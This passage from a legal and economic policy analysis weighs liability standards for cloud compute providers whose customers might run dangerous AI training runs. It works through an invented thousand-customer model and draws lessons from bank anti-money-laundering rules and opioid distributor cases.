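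What a rule prohibits matters at least as much to a provider as the mental state it requires. Harbor can estimate a run's FLOP from its own billing records, but it cannot measure superintelligence. If a ban depended on a model's abilities, a knowledge standard would rarely reach providers that only rented out chips, unless the developer had confided in them. With the same standard, a ban on runs above a certain size would reach many more.

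The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, took the second course in a draft international agreement published in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For *post-training*, the further training that turns a general model into a useful product, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP.

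These limits are far below those in American bills. At 40 per cent of top speed, Harbor's 50,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. Aster could not plausibly claim to have passed the limit by miscalculation, and Harbor could not plausibly claim that a 90-day order might have stayed below it. With a limit this low, a provider that knows about the order comes close to knowing about the offence.

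The draft also limits where people may keep chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary AI servers and, at full speed, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. So the limit applies long before a cluster could carry out a prohibited run, and an inspector who found an undeclared cluster would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model on it.

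The agreement would require each government to stop prohibited runs on its own territory. The mental state needed to convict a provider would therefore depend on national law, and could differ among members that had accepted the same FLOP limit. American prosecutors might have to prove that a provider shared its customer's purpose, while a Dutch court could convict a provider that had consciously accepted a considerable chance of a prohibited run.

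Some measures penalise the provider for its part in the customer's training run, others penalise it for failing to carry out a check, and the export statute does both.

| Measure | Provider answers for the customer's use of the chips | Provider answers for skipping a check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule, section 744.24 | Yes, with "knowledge" of the customer; prison only for willfulness | Indirectly, as evidence of knowledge | In force since 19 November 2026 |
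| BIS policy statement, May 2025 | Yes, with "knowledge" that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | No | Published as guidance |
| Chip licences for China, January 2026 | No | Yes, as a licence condition on the buyer's screening | In force |
| Commerce Department know-your-customer proposal, 2024 | No | Yes; no mental state for identification, "knowledge" for reports on AI training | Proposed |
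| California SB 1047 | No | Yes; no mental state; up to $50,000 for a first violation | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Massachusetts SD 1909 | No | Yes | Not enacted |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | No | Yes, for vetting and reporting | Lapsed |
| Cloud Security Act | No | No, because reporting is voluntary | Bill |
| Microsoft's proposal | No | Yes | Company proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Possibly, as an accomplice who intends to help | Its penalties are for violating the ban | Bill |
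| Draft international agreement | Depends on each country's law | Yes, for undeclared clusters above 16 H100s, through national law | Draft by a non-profit |

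## How would each standard change what providers check?

Before Harbor signs with a customer like Aster, it decides how much to find out. The threat of liability can be effective even if no one pays, as long as it changes that decision. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in auditors, banks and employers since the 1980s, and much of their reasoning applies to companies that rent out chips.

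### Providers as gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) gives the standard account of gatekeeper liability, which falls on people who could stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate, though they are not the main culprits and don't gain most from it. For example, an auditor who won't approve false accounts can keep a fraudulent company off the stock market.

In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang gives several reasons not to rely only on punishing the culprit more harshly. Like Aster, culprits may have no money left. Prison is expensive, and a legislature that uses its longest sentences on lesser crimes has no harsher sentence left to deter worse ones. If the state can't rely on harsher penalties, it has to catch more wrongdoers, which is also expensive. A business that deals with them directly can often spot them earlier and at lower cost.

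Huang reduces Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper to three: it can stop the wrong, it can do so more cheaply than the police, and it has its own reason to try. Compute providers do well on the first, since they can switch off the chips. They only partly meet the second, because they can cheaply verify who a customer is but can hardly tell what its model will do. They do worst on the third, because few customers will pay extra to rent from a company known for turning people away, whereas a strict auditor can charge more because investors trust its clients.

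The provider also depends on fees from the customers it is supposed to police. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) lists this conflict among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with the risk that gatekeepers work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing. The conflict is severe for a specialised provider that earns half its revenue from one contract.

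*Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) describes a trade-off for legislatures. More liability makes gatekeepers watch their clients more closely, but it also makes them raise their prices, which may drive out honest clients while dishonest ones stay.

### The reward for ignorance

A mental-state requirement lets people who know nothing go ahead safely. Hamdani (2007), in *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance*, points out that this matters less when ignorance could hurt them in other ways. Harbor will find out whether Aster can pay $216 million, because a mistake could ruin Harbor. But if the law requires knowledge, Harbor loses nothing by not knowing whether Aster has a permit. Hamdani expects strict liability to be most useful for facts like the permit, and uses this to explain why the law may hold a shop liable for selling alcohol to a minor whatever the shopkeeper believed about the buyer's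 age.

Strict liability can discourage curiosity too, in a different way. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that a company which polices its staff also produces evidence against itself. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate this with a firm that pays a fixed fine whenever the authorities catch an employee's wrongdoing:

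- Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities catch one in five. The firm expects to pay one fine.
- With monitoring, only three break the law, but the authorities catch half of them. The firm expects to pay one and a half fines.

In the example, monitoring prevents two wrongs but raises the firm's expected fines by half, however large the fine is. Raising the fine only makes monitoring less attractive. The problem disappears if the law fines only firms that failed to monitor. A firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine, so if the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, monitoring halves the firm's expected costs.

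In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) similarly argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts cannot fix this by adjusting liability rules, and that regulation is urgently needed before any harm occurs.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish *preventive* measures, which make a wrong harder to commit without making it easier to detect, from *policing* measures, which raise the chance that someone detects it. They write about employees, but the distinction is useful for customers as well. If Harbor investigates Aster before signing and turns it away, no run takes place on Harbor's chips, so no one can sue Harbor over one. If Harbor instead accepts Aster and logs the chips' activity for 90 days, a prosecutor can demand the logs. A strictly liable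 provider therefore has a good reason to screen new customers and a much weaker one to monitor the customers it has accepted. Under a knowledge standard, keeping logs is even riskier for the provider, because they may prove that it knew.

### The Hand formula

Negligence depends on what reasonable care requires. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote *Peoni*, gave the best-known definition in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour while the man in charge was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours.

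Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, and usually just ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is useful here because it includes the cost of precautions, which for a compute provider includes the profit it loses by turning away customers who would have done nothing wrong.

### A thousand invented customers

The following model is invented, and its figures are chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A provider has 1,000 customers.

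- Ten of them are going to carry out dangerous runs.
- Each customer brings in $5 million of profit.
- A check costs $100,000. It exposes 80 per cent of dangerous customers and wrongly implicates 5 per cent of innocent ones. The provider refuses everyone who fails.
- A dangerous run does $250 million of harm on average, and a liable provider pays for all of it. Most such runs hurt nobody, but a 1-in-80 chance of a $20 billion blackout comes to $250 million.
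- Red flags mark 100 customers, who include eight of the dangerous ones.

An 80 per cent success rate is generous, given how little a provider can see of a customer's model.

If the law requires purpose or knowledge, the provider checks nobody and so stops no dangerous customers. A flagged customer has an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, far below the high probability that willful blindness requires. Checking would only hurt the provider. If it checked the 100 flagged customers, 6.4 dangerous ones and 4.6 innocent ones would fail on average, so a customer who failed would have a 58 per cent chance of being dangerous. That would bring the provider much closer to knowledge. If it then refused all 11, it would have spent $10 million on checks and given up $55 million of profit. Not checking therefore leaves it $65 million better off, or $650,000 per flagged customer.

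Under a recklessness standard, the provider checks only the 100 flagged customers, assuming that a jury would call an 8 per cent chance of mass harm a substantial risk. Serving all 100 unchecked would expose the provider to liability for eight dangerous runs, or $2 billion, so spending $65 million is clearly worthwhile. Checking stops 6.4 of those runs and leads the provider to refuse 4.6 innocent customers. The provider doesn't check the other 900 customers, two of whom are dangerous, because it isn't aware of any particular risk among them.

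About 1.8 per cent of flagged customers who pass the provider's check are still dangerous. *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness* (Parameswaran, 2021), a draft paper, treats conduct as reckless once its expected harm outweighs its benefit. If a customer is worth $5 million and could cause $250 million of harm, serving it is reckless on this view when the chance that it is dangerous is above 2 per cent. A flagged customer is above that threshold until the provider checks it, and just below it after passing.

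Negligence requires applying the Hand formula to one precaution at a time. Checking the flagged customers costs $65 million and prevents $1.6 billion of expected harm. Extending the checks to the other 900 costs another $90 million, identifies 1.6 more dangerous customers and wrongly implicates 44.9 innocent ones. Refusing both groups loses $232.5 million of profit, which brings the extra burden to $322.5 million. That is less than the $400 million of expected harm prevented, so reasonable care requires checking everyone. In total, the provider stops eight runs and refuses 49.5 innocent customers, at a cost of $387.5 million. It owes nothing for the two runs it misses, because it took reasonable care.

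Under strict liability, the provider runs the same checks because it weighs the same figures. It also pays $500 million for the two dangerous runs that the checks miss.

| Standard | Customers checked | Dangerous runs stopped | Innocent customers refused | Cost of checks and refusals | Damages paid | Harm from remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $2,500 million |
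| Recklessness | 100 | 6.4 | 4.6 | $65 million | $0 | $900 million |
| Negligence | 1,000 | 8 | 49.5 | $387.5 million | $0 | $500 million |
| Strict liability | 1,000 | 8 | 49.5 | $387.5 million | $500 million | $500 million |

Moving from knowledge to recklessness accounts for most of the dangerous runs stopped. Moving from recklessness to negligence stops another 1.6 runs at about five times the cost, which is worthwhile only if a dangerous run does more than about $202 million of harm. Nobody knows the true figure. If it is $150 million instead of $250 million, checking the other 900 customers still costs $322.5 million but prevents only $240 million of harm. A strictly liable provider would then stop after checking the flagged customers, and the Hand formula would require no more than that.

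At $150 million per run, checking everyone costs $387.5 million and prevents $1.2 billion of harm. The first 100 checks produce 80 per cent of that benefit for about a sixth of the cost. A court could easily miss this if it compares checking everyone only with checking nobody.

### Innocent customers who lose their chips

The provider counts the profit it loses when it refuses an innocent customer, but not what the customer loses. A start-up may miss a product launch or pay more to rent elsewhere. Among the 900 customers without red flags, the provider refuses 28 innocent ones for every dangerous one it stops, compared with less than one among the flagged customers.

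Counting the customers' own losses can reverse the comparison between standards. Checking everyone is better than checking only flagged customers by $77.5 million ($400 million minus $322.5 million), but that advantage disappears if each innocent customer loses more than about $1.7 million when refused. Huang suggests that where gatekeeping hurts outsiders, lawmakers should adjust the amount of liability or move towards a negligence rule.

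Strict liability can cause more refusals than the table shows. The provider pays damages for every dangerous customer it accepts, however carefully it checked, so accepting a flagged customer who passes the check is still a risk. Once a dangerous run costs the provider more than about $272 million, refusing all 100 flagged customers is cheaper than checking them, even though 92 are innocent. A clear negligence standard never creates this incentive, because the provider owes no damages for customers who pass.

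Strict liability would also hurt small customers. A university lab might bring in $200,000 of profit and look as risky as any other customer without a red flag. The check costs $100,000, and the chance of missing a dangerous run adds about $111,000 in expected damages, so the provider is better off refusing the lab without checking it. Under negligence, the provider pays for the check, owes nothing more, and keeps the lab as a customer, with $100,000 of profit left over.

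Strict liability could also raise prices and drive honest customers away, as Hamdani points out. A provider would have to charge each of the 942.5 customers it keeps about $530,000 more to recover $500 million of damages. If 200 honest customers left for a cheaper competitor, the increase would be about $670,000 for each remaining customer, and more might leave. A customer planning something dangerous may have few other providers to choose from and may not mind the price.

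### Worse checks and smaller companies

If the check wrongly implicates 7 per cent of innocent customers instead of 5, checking the 900 customers without red flags costs about $412 million, more than the $400 million of harm it prevents. A much worse check, which exposes only 60 per cent of dangerous customers and implicates 15 per cent of innocent ones, is still worth using on the 100 flagged customers, because it costs $103 million and prevents $1.2 billion of harm. Using it on everyone else would cost $769.5 million and prevent $300 million. With this check, negligence and recklessness lead to the same result. A strictly liable provider would refuse all the flagged customers without checking them, because refusing them loses $500 million of profit, while checking them and paying for the 3.2 dangerous runs that the check misses would cost about $903 million.

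A provider's assets also affect whom it checks, because no company can pay more than it has. Harbor's owners have $3 billion to lose, so, ignoring insurance, they would count a 1-in-80 chance of a $20 billion blackout as a cost of $37.5 million, not $250 million. Harbor would still check flagged customers. It would not check the others, even if that were legally negligent, because it would expect to pay only $75 million for the two dangerous runs among them, less than the checks would cost. A company the size of Microsoft could pay the full damages, so it would check everyone under the same law.

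For a provider with only $700 million, the type of standard makes a difference. Its owners count $8.75 million for each dangerous run.

- Under strict liability, checking the flagged customers saves them damages on the 6.4 runs they stop. That comes to $56 million, which is less than the $65 million cost, so they check nobody.
- Under recklessness or negligence, checking also frees them from liability for the 1.6 flagged runs they miss. The saving is $70 million, and they go ahead.

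Arlen and Kraakman say in a footnote that a duty-based rule may work better than strict liability when a firm might go bankrupt. But a provider with less than $650 million would check nobody under any of the three standards.

One answer is to impose smaller penalties that companies can pay. Huang reports a proposal by the law professor John Coffee to base gatekeepers' penalties on their annual revenue. In the model, fining a strictly liable provider $11 million for every dangerous run it served, whether or not the run hurt anyone, would be enough to make it check its flagged customers. But the government would have difficulty finding the runs that hurt nobody.

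Prison is the other option, because executives can serve a sentence even if the company is worthless. Few legislatures would want to imprison someone for an honest mistake, so prison fits the higher culpability standards better.

### What the provider expects courts to do

Providers have to guess what a court will consider reasonable. Suppose a provider's lawyers think a court is as likely as not to accept checks on the flagged customers alone. If the provider skips the other 900, its expected liability for two runs is then $250 million, half the usual amount. Checking them costs $322.5 million, so the provider skips them, even though the checks are justified under the Hand formula.

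Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. If the provider fears that jurors who have just heard about a blackout will call any check inadequate, it faces something close to strict liability and may drop every customer with a red flag. Arlen and Kraakman, citing earlier work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, note that this kind of uncertainty distorts behaviour even if courts are right on average. They still expect a badly defined monitoring duty to produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

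Providers may also misjudge their chances of being caught. Parameswaran uses this to dispute Hamdani's case for strict liability. In the model, a strictly liable provider that thinks a dangerous run will cost it $500 million refuses all the flagged customers, and one that expects a cost of $125 million never checks the unflagged ones. Under a recklessness standard, both providers check the 100 flagged customers and serve those who pass.

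Parameswaran goes further and finds that a recklessness standard leads people to check about as much as they should, if courts also punish willful blindness. This result requires a broad version of that doctrine, in which a court treats someone who skipped a worthwhile check as though the check had found a problem. Under *Global-Tech*, the provider must first believe there is a high probability that the customer is dangerous, and nobody could believe that about a customer with a 1-in-450 chance of being dangerous. Providers in real courts' jurisdictions would therefore leave the 900 customers unchecked. If courts don't punish willful blindness at all, Parameswaran finds that the best standard lies between recklessness and strict liability.

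How the government pursues developers also affects what the provider checks. Huang observes that a state can deter wrongdoers equally well by catching many and punishing them lightly, or by catching few and punishing them heavily. The second approach is weaker at deterring the gatekeepers who are supposed to stop wrongdoers, because fewer cases against wrongdoers also mean fewer cases against gatekeepers. If half as many dangerous runs came to light, the provider's expected cost would fall to $125 million per run, and it would have no reason to check customers without red flags, however long the sentences for developers.

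### Customers who go elsewhere

Stopping a run at one provider prevents harm only if the customer doesn't train the same model somewhere else. If half of the dangerous customers whom the provider refuses rent chips in a country without such a law, checking the 900 customers without red flags prevents $200 million of harm and costs $322.5 million. The provider would still check them, because its liability ends when the customer leaves. Checking the flagged customers would remain worthwhile even if 19 out of 20 of the dangerous ones found chips abroad.

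Huang compares this kind of protection to raising a levee on one side of a river, which may only push the flood to the other side. Residents there then raise their own levee, and both sides pay for more than they need. Providers could similarly compete to look stricter than one another. Huang thinks a negligence rule or a fixed list of required acts handles this problem better than strict liability does.

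The problem is smaller for the largest runs, which few companies can host, and smaller still if those companies face similar rules. But if one large provider operates under a knowledge standard while its competitors must take reasonable care, customers the competitors refuse can turn to that provider, and the law will reward it for not investigating them.

### A duty to check, or a safe harbour

A legislature that wants to keep the knowledge standard for serious penalties can still require checks. Suppose it requires providers to check every customer with a red flag and refuse those who fail, and fines providers that don't comply. The provider checks the 100 flagged customers, stops 6.4 runs, refuses 4.6 innocent customers and spends $65 million. The recklessness standard produces the same result, but under this rule nobody has to prove what the staff were thinking.

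The rule should define the red flags. Under a plain recklessness standard, the provider saves $65 million if its sales staff never notice them, so it still has a financial reason, though a smaller one, to stay ignorant. A list that includes very large orders, hidden owners and unanswered questions about permits would make them much harder to overlook.

The fine also has to be large enough to outweigh what a provider saves by skipping checks. Skipping one check on a flagged customer saves $650,000 on average, mostly because a check can force the provider to refuse a profitable customer. If inspectors examine one file in five, the fine has to exceed $3.25 million per skipped check. California's SB 1047 would have capped an operator's fines for related violations at $10 million, so a provider in the model would pay the fines rather than check any customers.

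A duty to check also does little if the provider can ignore the result. A flagged customer who fails the check has a 58 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a provider could argue that this is not knowledge and sign the contract. One remedy is to require the provider to report the 11 customers who fail to a regulator and wait for a decision. If the regulator cleared the innocent customers and ordered the provider to refuse the dangerous ones, the provider's cost would fall to $42 million, the profit lost from the 6.4 dangerous customers. A provider that kept serving a customer after such an order would plainly have knowledge.

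Duties like these are not unusual. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already require large firms to include inspection rights in their contracts with other companies, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. It warns that a badly designed scheme gives the enforcing firm power without accountability, which would be a concern if a few providers could decide which developers get chips.

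A safe harbour for providers that check encourages checking only if they would otherwise risk liability for not checking. A provider that is liable only for what it knows can already avoid liability by not checking, so the safe harbour gives it no added protection. Justice Sotomayor made the same objection about internet companies in *Cox*. A safe harbour could still remove the fear that a check will create evidence, for instance by barring prosecutors from using the results of a promptly reported check to prove knowledge. That would make checking less risky but would not give the provider a reason to do it.

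A safe harbour has a large effect when combined with strict liability. If providers that check their flagged customers are immune, a strictly liable provider will pay $65 million to use the safe harbour rather than $887.5 million without it. It also no longer has to guess what a jury will think reasonable. But it will do only what the rule lists. The 3.6 dangerous runs that remain would do $900 million of harm on average, and the victims would have no claim against the provider.

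Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixture of the two approaches. A firm that neglects its duties to monitor and report pays a high penalty. A firm that fulfils them pays less, but still enough to cover the harm, adjusted upwards for undetected wrongs. Under this rule, checking would reduce a compute provider's penalty for a dangerous run but never eliminate it. The provider would have a reason to keep records and report what it found, and the price of its chips would still include the cost of the damage done by the runs it missed.

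## What happened when banks, drug distributors and websites had to answer for customers?

The last section used a hypothetical provider with a thousand customers and assumed that it always weighed its costs correctly. Banks, drug distributors and websites have had to answer for their customers under three different sets of rules, and courts, auditors and economists have recorded much of what happened.

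### Banks have to look as well as know

Since 1986 it has been a federal crime to move more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds through a bank while knowing the money comes from crime. A banker can get up to 10 years in prison even if the banker doesn't care whether the customer's crimes succeed. Under this knowledge standard alone, a banker would benefit from asking no questions, as Harbor would.

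Congress therefore required banks to help the government detect money laundering, through the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws that expanded it. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, recounts the history in a proposed rule. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for monitoring programmes: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the programmes compulsory and added checks on customers' identities. A 2016 FinCEN rule, which banks had to follow from 2018, required them to find out who owns the companies they serve.

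Banks must also file a suspicious-activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves criminal money. A bank can breach these duties even if the customer turns out to be honest. The mental state the government has to prove depends on the kind of action it brings against the bank.

| Consequence for the bank | Mental state |
|---|---|
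| Conviction for handling criminal proceeds | Knowledge that the money comes from crime |
| Conviction for an inadequate programme or missing reports | Willfulness, meaning awareness that the conduct is unlawful |
| Large civil fines for the same failures | Willfulness, which in civil cases includes recklessness |
| Small civil fines ($500 per violation, or $50,000 for a pattern, before inflation) | Negligence |

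A customer cannot sue a bank for reporting them, but the report does not protect the bank from prosecution if it keeps handling money it knows to be criminal.

### More reports, less information

Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 81,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1997, the reporting system's first full year. In 2025 they filed 2.19 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), and casinos, securities dealers and other businesses brought the total to 4.1 million.

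*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) offers an explanation for this kind of growth. Banks know more about their customers than investigators do, and investigators rely on banks' reports to choose their targets. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report laundering that later comes to light, but pays almost nothing for reporting an honest customer. Higher fines therefore lead banks to file reports on weaker suspicion. If a bank reports every customer, its reports no longer help investigators decide whom to pursue.

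With the invented customers, reports become less useful when the provider files too many. Suppose a regulator can investigate 20 reports. If the provider reports only the 11 flagged customers who failed its check, the regulator investigates them all and finds 6.4 dangerous ones on average. If the provider reports all 100 flagged customers and the regulator picks 20 at random, it finds 1.6. If the provider reports all 1,000 customers, the regulator finds 0.2. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

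The evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (2009), Unger and van Waarden found that in most countries reports had become more numerous and less informative because businesses feared punishment for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), Gara, Manaresi and colleagues compared Italian banks' reports before and after government inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. One possible reason is that inspectors can criticise a bank for careless reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine for undetected laundering only encourages banks to report more.

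It is hard to tell how much suspicious-activity reports help. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* notes that the main suspects appeared in such reports in nearly 80 per cent of the US tax agency's criminal investigations. But businesses file millions of these reports a year, so a suspect may well appear in one that nobody used. The review *Money Laundering* (2006) found that the system helped investigators, but that the data weakly suggested no major effect on crime.

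### Customers whom banks dropped

A bank that fears fines can also close the accounts of anyone who looks risky, a practice called *de-risking*. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would stop serving them. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home, and had to go to court to keep its account a while longer. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated from a survey that 80 per cent of banks along the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk.

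Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found a similar retreat from business across borders. The number of banks holding accounts for foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, but this still cut off many honest people there. Banks also had other reasons to close accounts, such as low profits, and none of these figures isolates the effect of the law.

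Being dropped by a compute provider could do more damage than losing a bank account. A small charity that loses its account can apply to hundreds of other banks, but a start-up that needs 50,000 chips may have fewer than ten providers to ask. If those providers all use the same list of red flags, a single one, such as a foreign investor, could shut the start-up out of the market.

### How TD Bank avoided looking

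TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to run an inadequate monitoring programme, file inaccurate reports on cash transactions and launder money. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) describes how senior executives kept the budget level each year under a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm", even as profits and risks grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not automatically monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. It told some branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and it let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close.

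Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. One gave staff over $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing its deposits. Five employees helped another by issuing dozens of cash-machine cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia. These employees knew what they were doing, but most of the case concerned people who avoided knowing. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly warned about gaps in its anti-money-laundering programme. For the charges over that programme, it was enough that executives knew it was broken, and prosecutors did not need to show that an executive knew of any launderer.

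An executive who kept the budget flat and never heard of a launderer would have escaped liability under a knowledge standard alone. The executive would probably not have been willfully blind under *Global-Tech* either, because they suspected no particular customer. The duty to run a programme covers that conduct. A compute law with a similar duty could punish Harbor for separating its security, billing and sales teams so thoroughly that nobody could put together what the teams knew about Aster.

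TD Bank's criminal penalty was about $1.89 billion, and White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* (2024) puts the total, including regulators' fines, at $3 billion. The bank also accepted a $434 billion cap on its US banks' assets, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). A cap limits growth, which makes it harder for a bank to treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

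TD's punishment came after almost a decade of poor monitoring. In October 2026 the Treasury fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, the Treasury's third-largest penalty after those against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and TD (Wiseman and Amiri, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*, 2026). The bank admitted willful violations. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time (Newsroom America, *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion*, 2026).

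### American reforms in 2025 and 2026

The US government is now trying to get fewer and better reports. FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 tells banks to concentrate on high-risk customers. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that regulators would ask whether a bank has designed an adequate programme and whether it carries the programme out "in all material respects". According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), bank regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. These rules were still proposals in late October. Under them, regulators would usually not act against a bank that missed one report, but could still act against one that ran its programme as TD did.

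Other changes make it harder to find out who is behind a company. Since March 2025 American companies have not had to report their owners to FinCEN, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In November FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to check a company's owners every time it opens another account, and to specify what banks must collect about each owner, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Shortly afterwards the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, published an evaluation of the United States. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) lists gaps in corporate transparency among the weaknesses the task force found. A legislature could once have considered letting compute providers consult the government's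 register of owners, but if Aster is an American company, it no longer has to be in the register.

### What carries over from banks to compute

Compute providers can cut off access at any time, as Egan and Heim point out, and unlike banks they have few large customers. A reporting rule limited to training runs near 10²⁶ FLOP might produce only dozens of reports a year, few enough for a regulator to read them all, so over-reporting would be a small problem. The problem would grow if legislators set the threshold near the export rule's 760 chips.

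Compute providers would find it harder than banks do to recognise a suspicious customer. Investigators have decades of convictions to study, and FinCEN publishes the patterns it finds in banks' reports (FinCEN, 2026). No comparable record of catastrophic training runs exists, so a provider could not tune its software to recognise one and would have to rely on facts about the customer, such as hidden owners or a missing permit. It would also learn little from its mistakes, because most of the dangerous runs it missed would hurt nobody and leave no trace.

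Timing is the largest difference. Launderers usually need a bank repeatedly, so a bank that misses one deposit may catch the next, but a compute provider may get only one chance. American banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it. If Harbor's staff became suspicious of Aster on day 40 and took all 30 days, the report would arrive on day 70. At 35 per cent of top speed, Aster's run would have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP four days earlier, on day 66.

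The British system suits that situation better. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a banker who handles money he suspects is criminal risks prosecution for laundering. The bank can protect itself by reporting the transaction and waiting for consent from the National Crime Agency. The agency has seven working days to object. If it objects, the bank must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. If a compute law worked this way, Harbor's chips would stay off while the permit office checked its files.

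### Sixteen suspicious orders out of 1.6 million

Drug distributors deliver medicines from manufacturers to pharmacies. A 1971 regulation requires distributors of controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers, to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the regulation, an order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or departs substantially from the normal pattern. A distributor that knowingly supplies drugs for illegal use commits a trafficking crime, while one that merely failed to report could face a civil fine for negligence, capped for decades at $10,000 per violation.

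Many distributors reported almost no suspicious orders. The DEA wrote to all of them in 2006 and 2007 to remind them of their duty to report, and McKesson, one of the three largest, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had ignored suspicious orders. Over the next five years, its Colorado warehouse processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson paid another $150 million in 2017, less than 0.1% of its annual sales. A smaller company, Rochester Drug Cooperative, flagged about 8,300 questionable orders between 2012 and 2016 and reported four to the DEA.

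Masters Pharmaceutical, a drug distributor, used a computer program that held back unusual orders, but employees reduced or deleted some of them so that the program would let the rest through. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the loss of the company's licence in 2017. It also confirmed that a distributor that detects a suspicious order must report it and either refuse to ship it or investigate and clear up the suspicion before shipping.

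The number of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped to American pharmacies rose from 8.4 billion in 2006 to 12.6 billion in 2012, according to the Washington Post's analysis of DEA data. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years.

The DEA did little with the reports it did receive. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency's national database held suspicious-order reports from only eight of about 1,400 registered manufacturers and distributors, because most sent theirs to local offices. A duty to report achieves little if the recipient cannot collect and use the reports.

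States, counties, cities and tribes filed more than 3,000 lawsuits against companies in the opioid trade. Many relied on *public nuisance*, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the whole community. It let governments sue over the epidemic without tracing particular pills to particular deaths. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen completed a settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. After a trial, a federal judge in West Virginia rejected the theory in 2022 and ruled for the same three companies, but an appeals court revived the case in October 2025. Prison sentences were rare, but the former chief executive of Rochester Drug Cooperative received 27 months after a jury convicted him of drug conspiracy.

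Congress raised the maximum civil fine for opioid distributors to $100,000 per violation in 2018, long after shipments had peaked. Companies ignored their duty while it was cheap to do so, and the large payments came more than a decade after the first warnings. That delay would make a similar system of little use against a catastrophic training run, even if the victims eventually won.

Two features of the opioid rules would suit compute providers. A rule like the one in *Masters* would stop Harbor from switching on the chips until it had resolved its doubts about Aster. The settlement requires the three distributors to pool their data in an independent clearinghouse, because a pharmacy could otherwise split its orders among them. Compute providers would need a similar clearinghouse to detect a training run split among them.

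Order size is weaker evidence of misuse for chips than for painkillers. Nine million pills for a town of 400 people are evidence of illegal use on their own, because doctors and regulators know roughly how many painkillers a town needs. No such baseline exists for chips, and an honest AI developer may need as many as a dangerous one.

### Why Craigslist closed its personals

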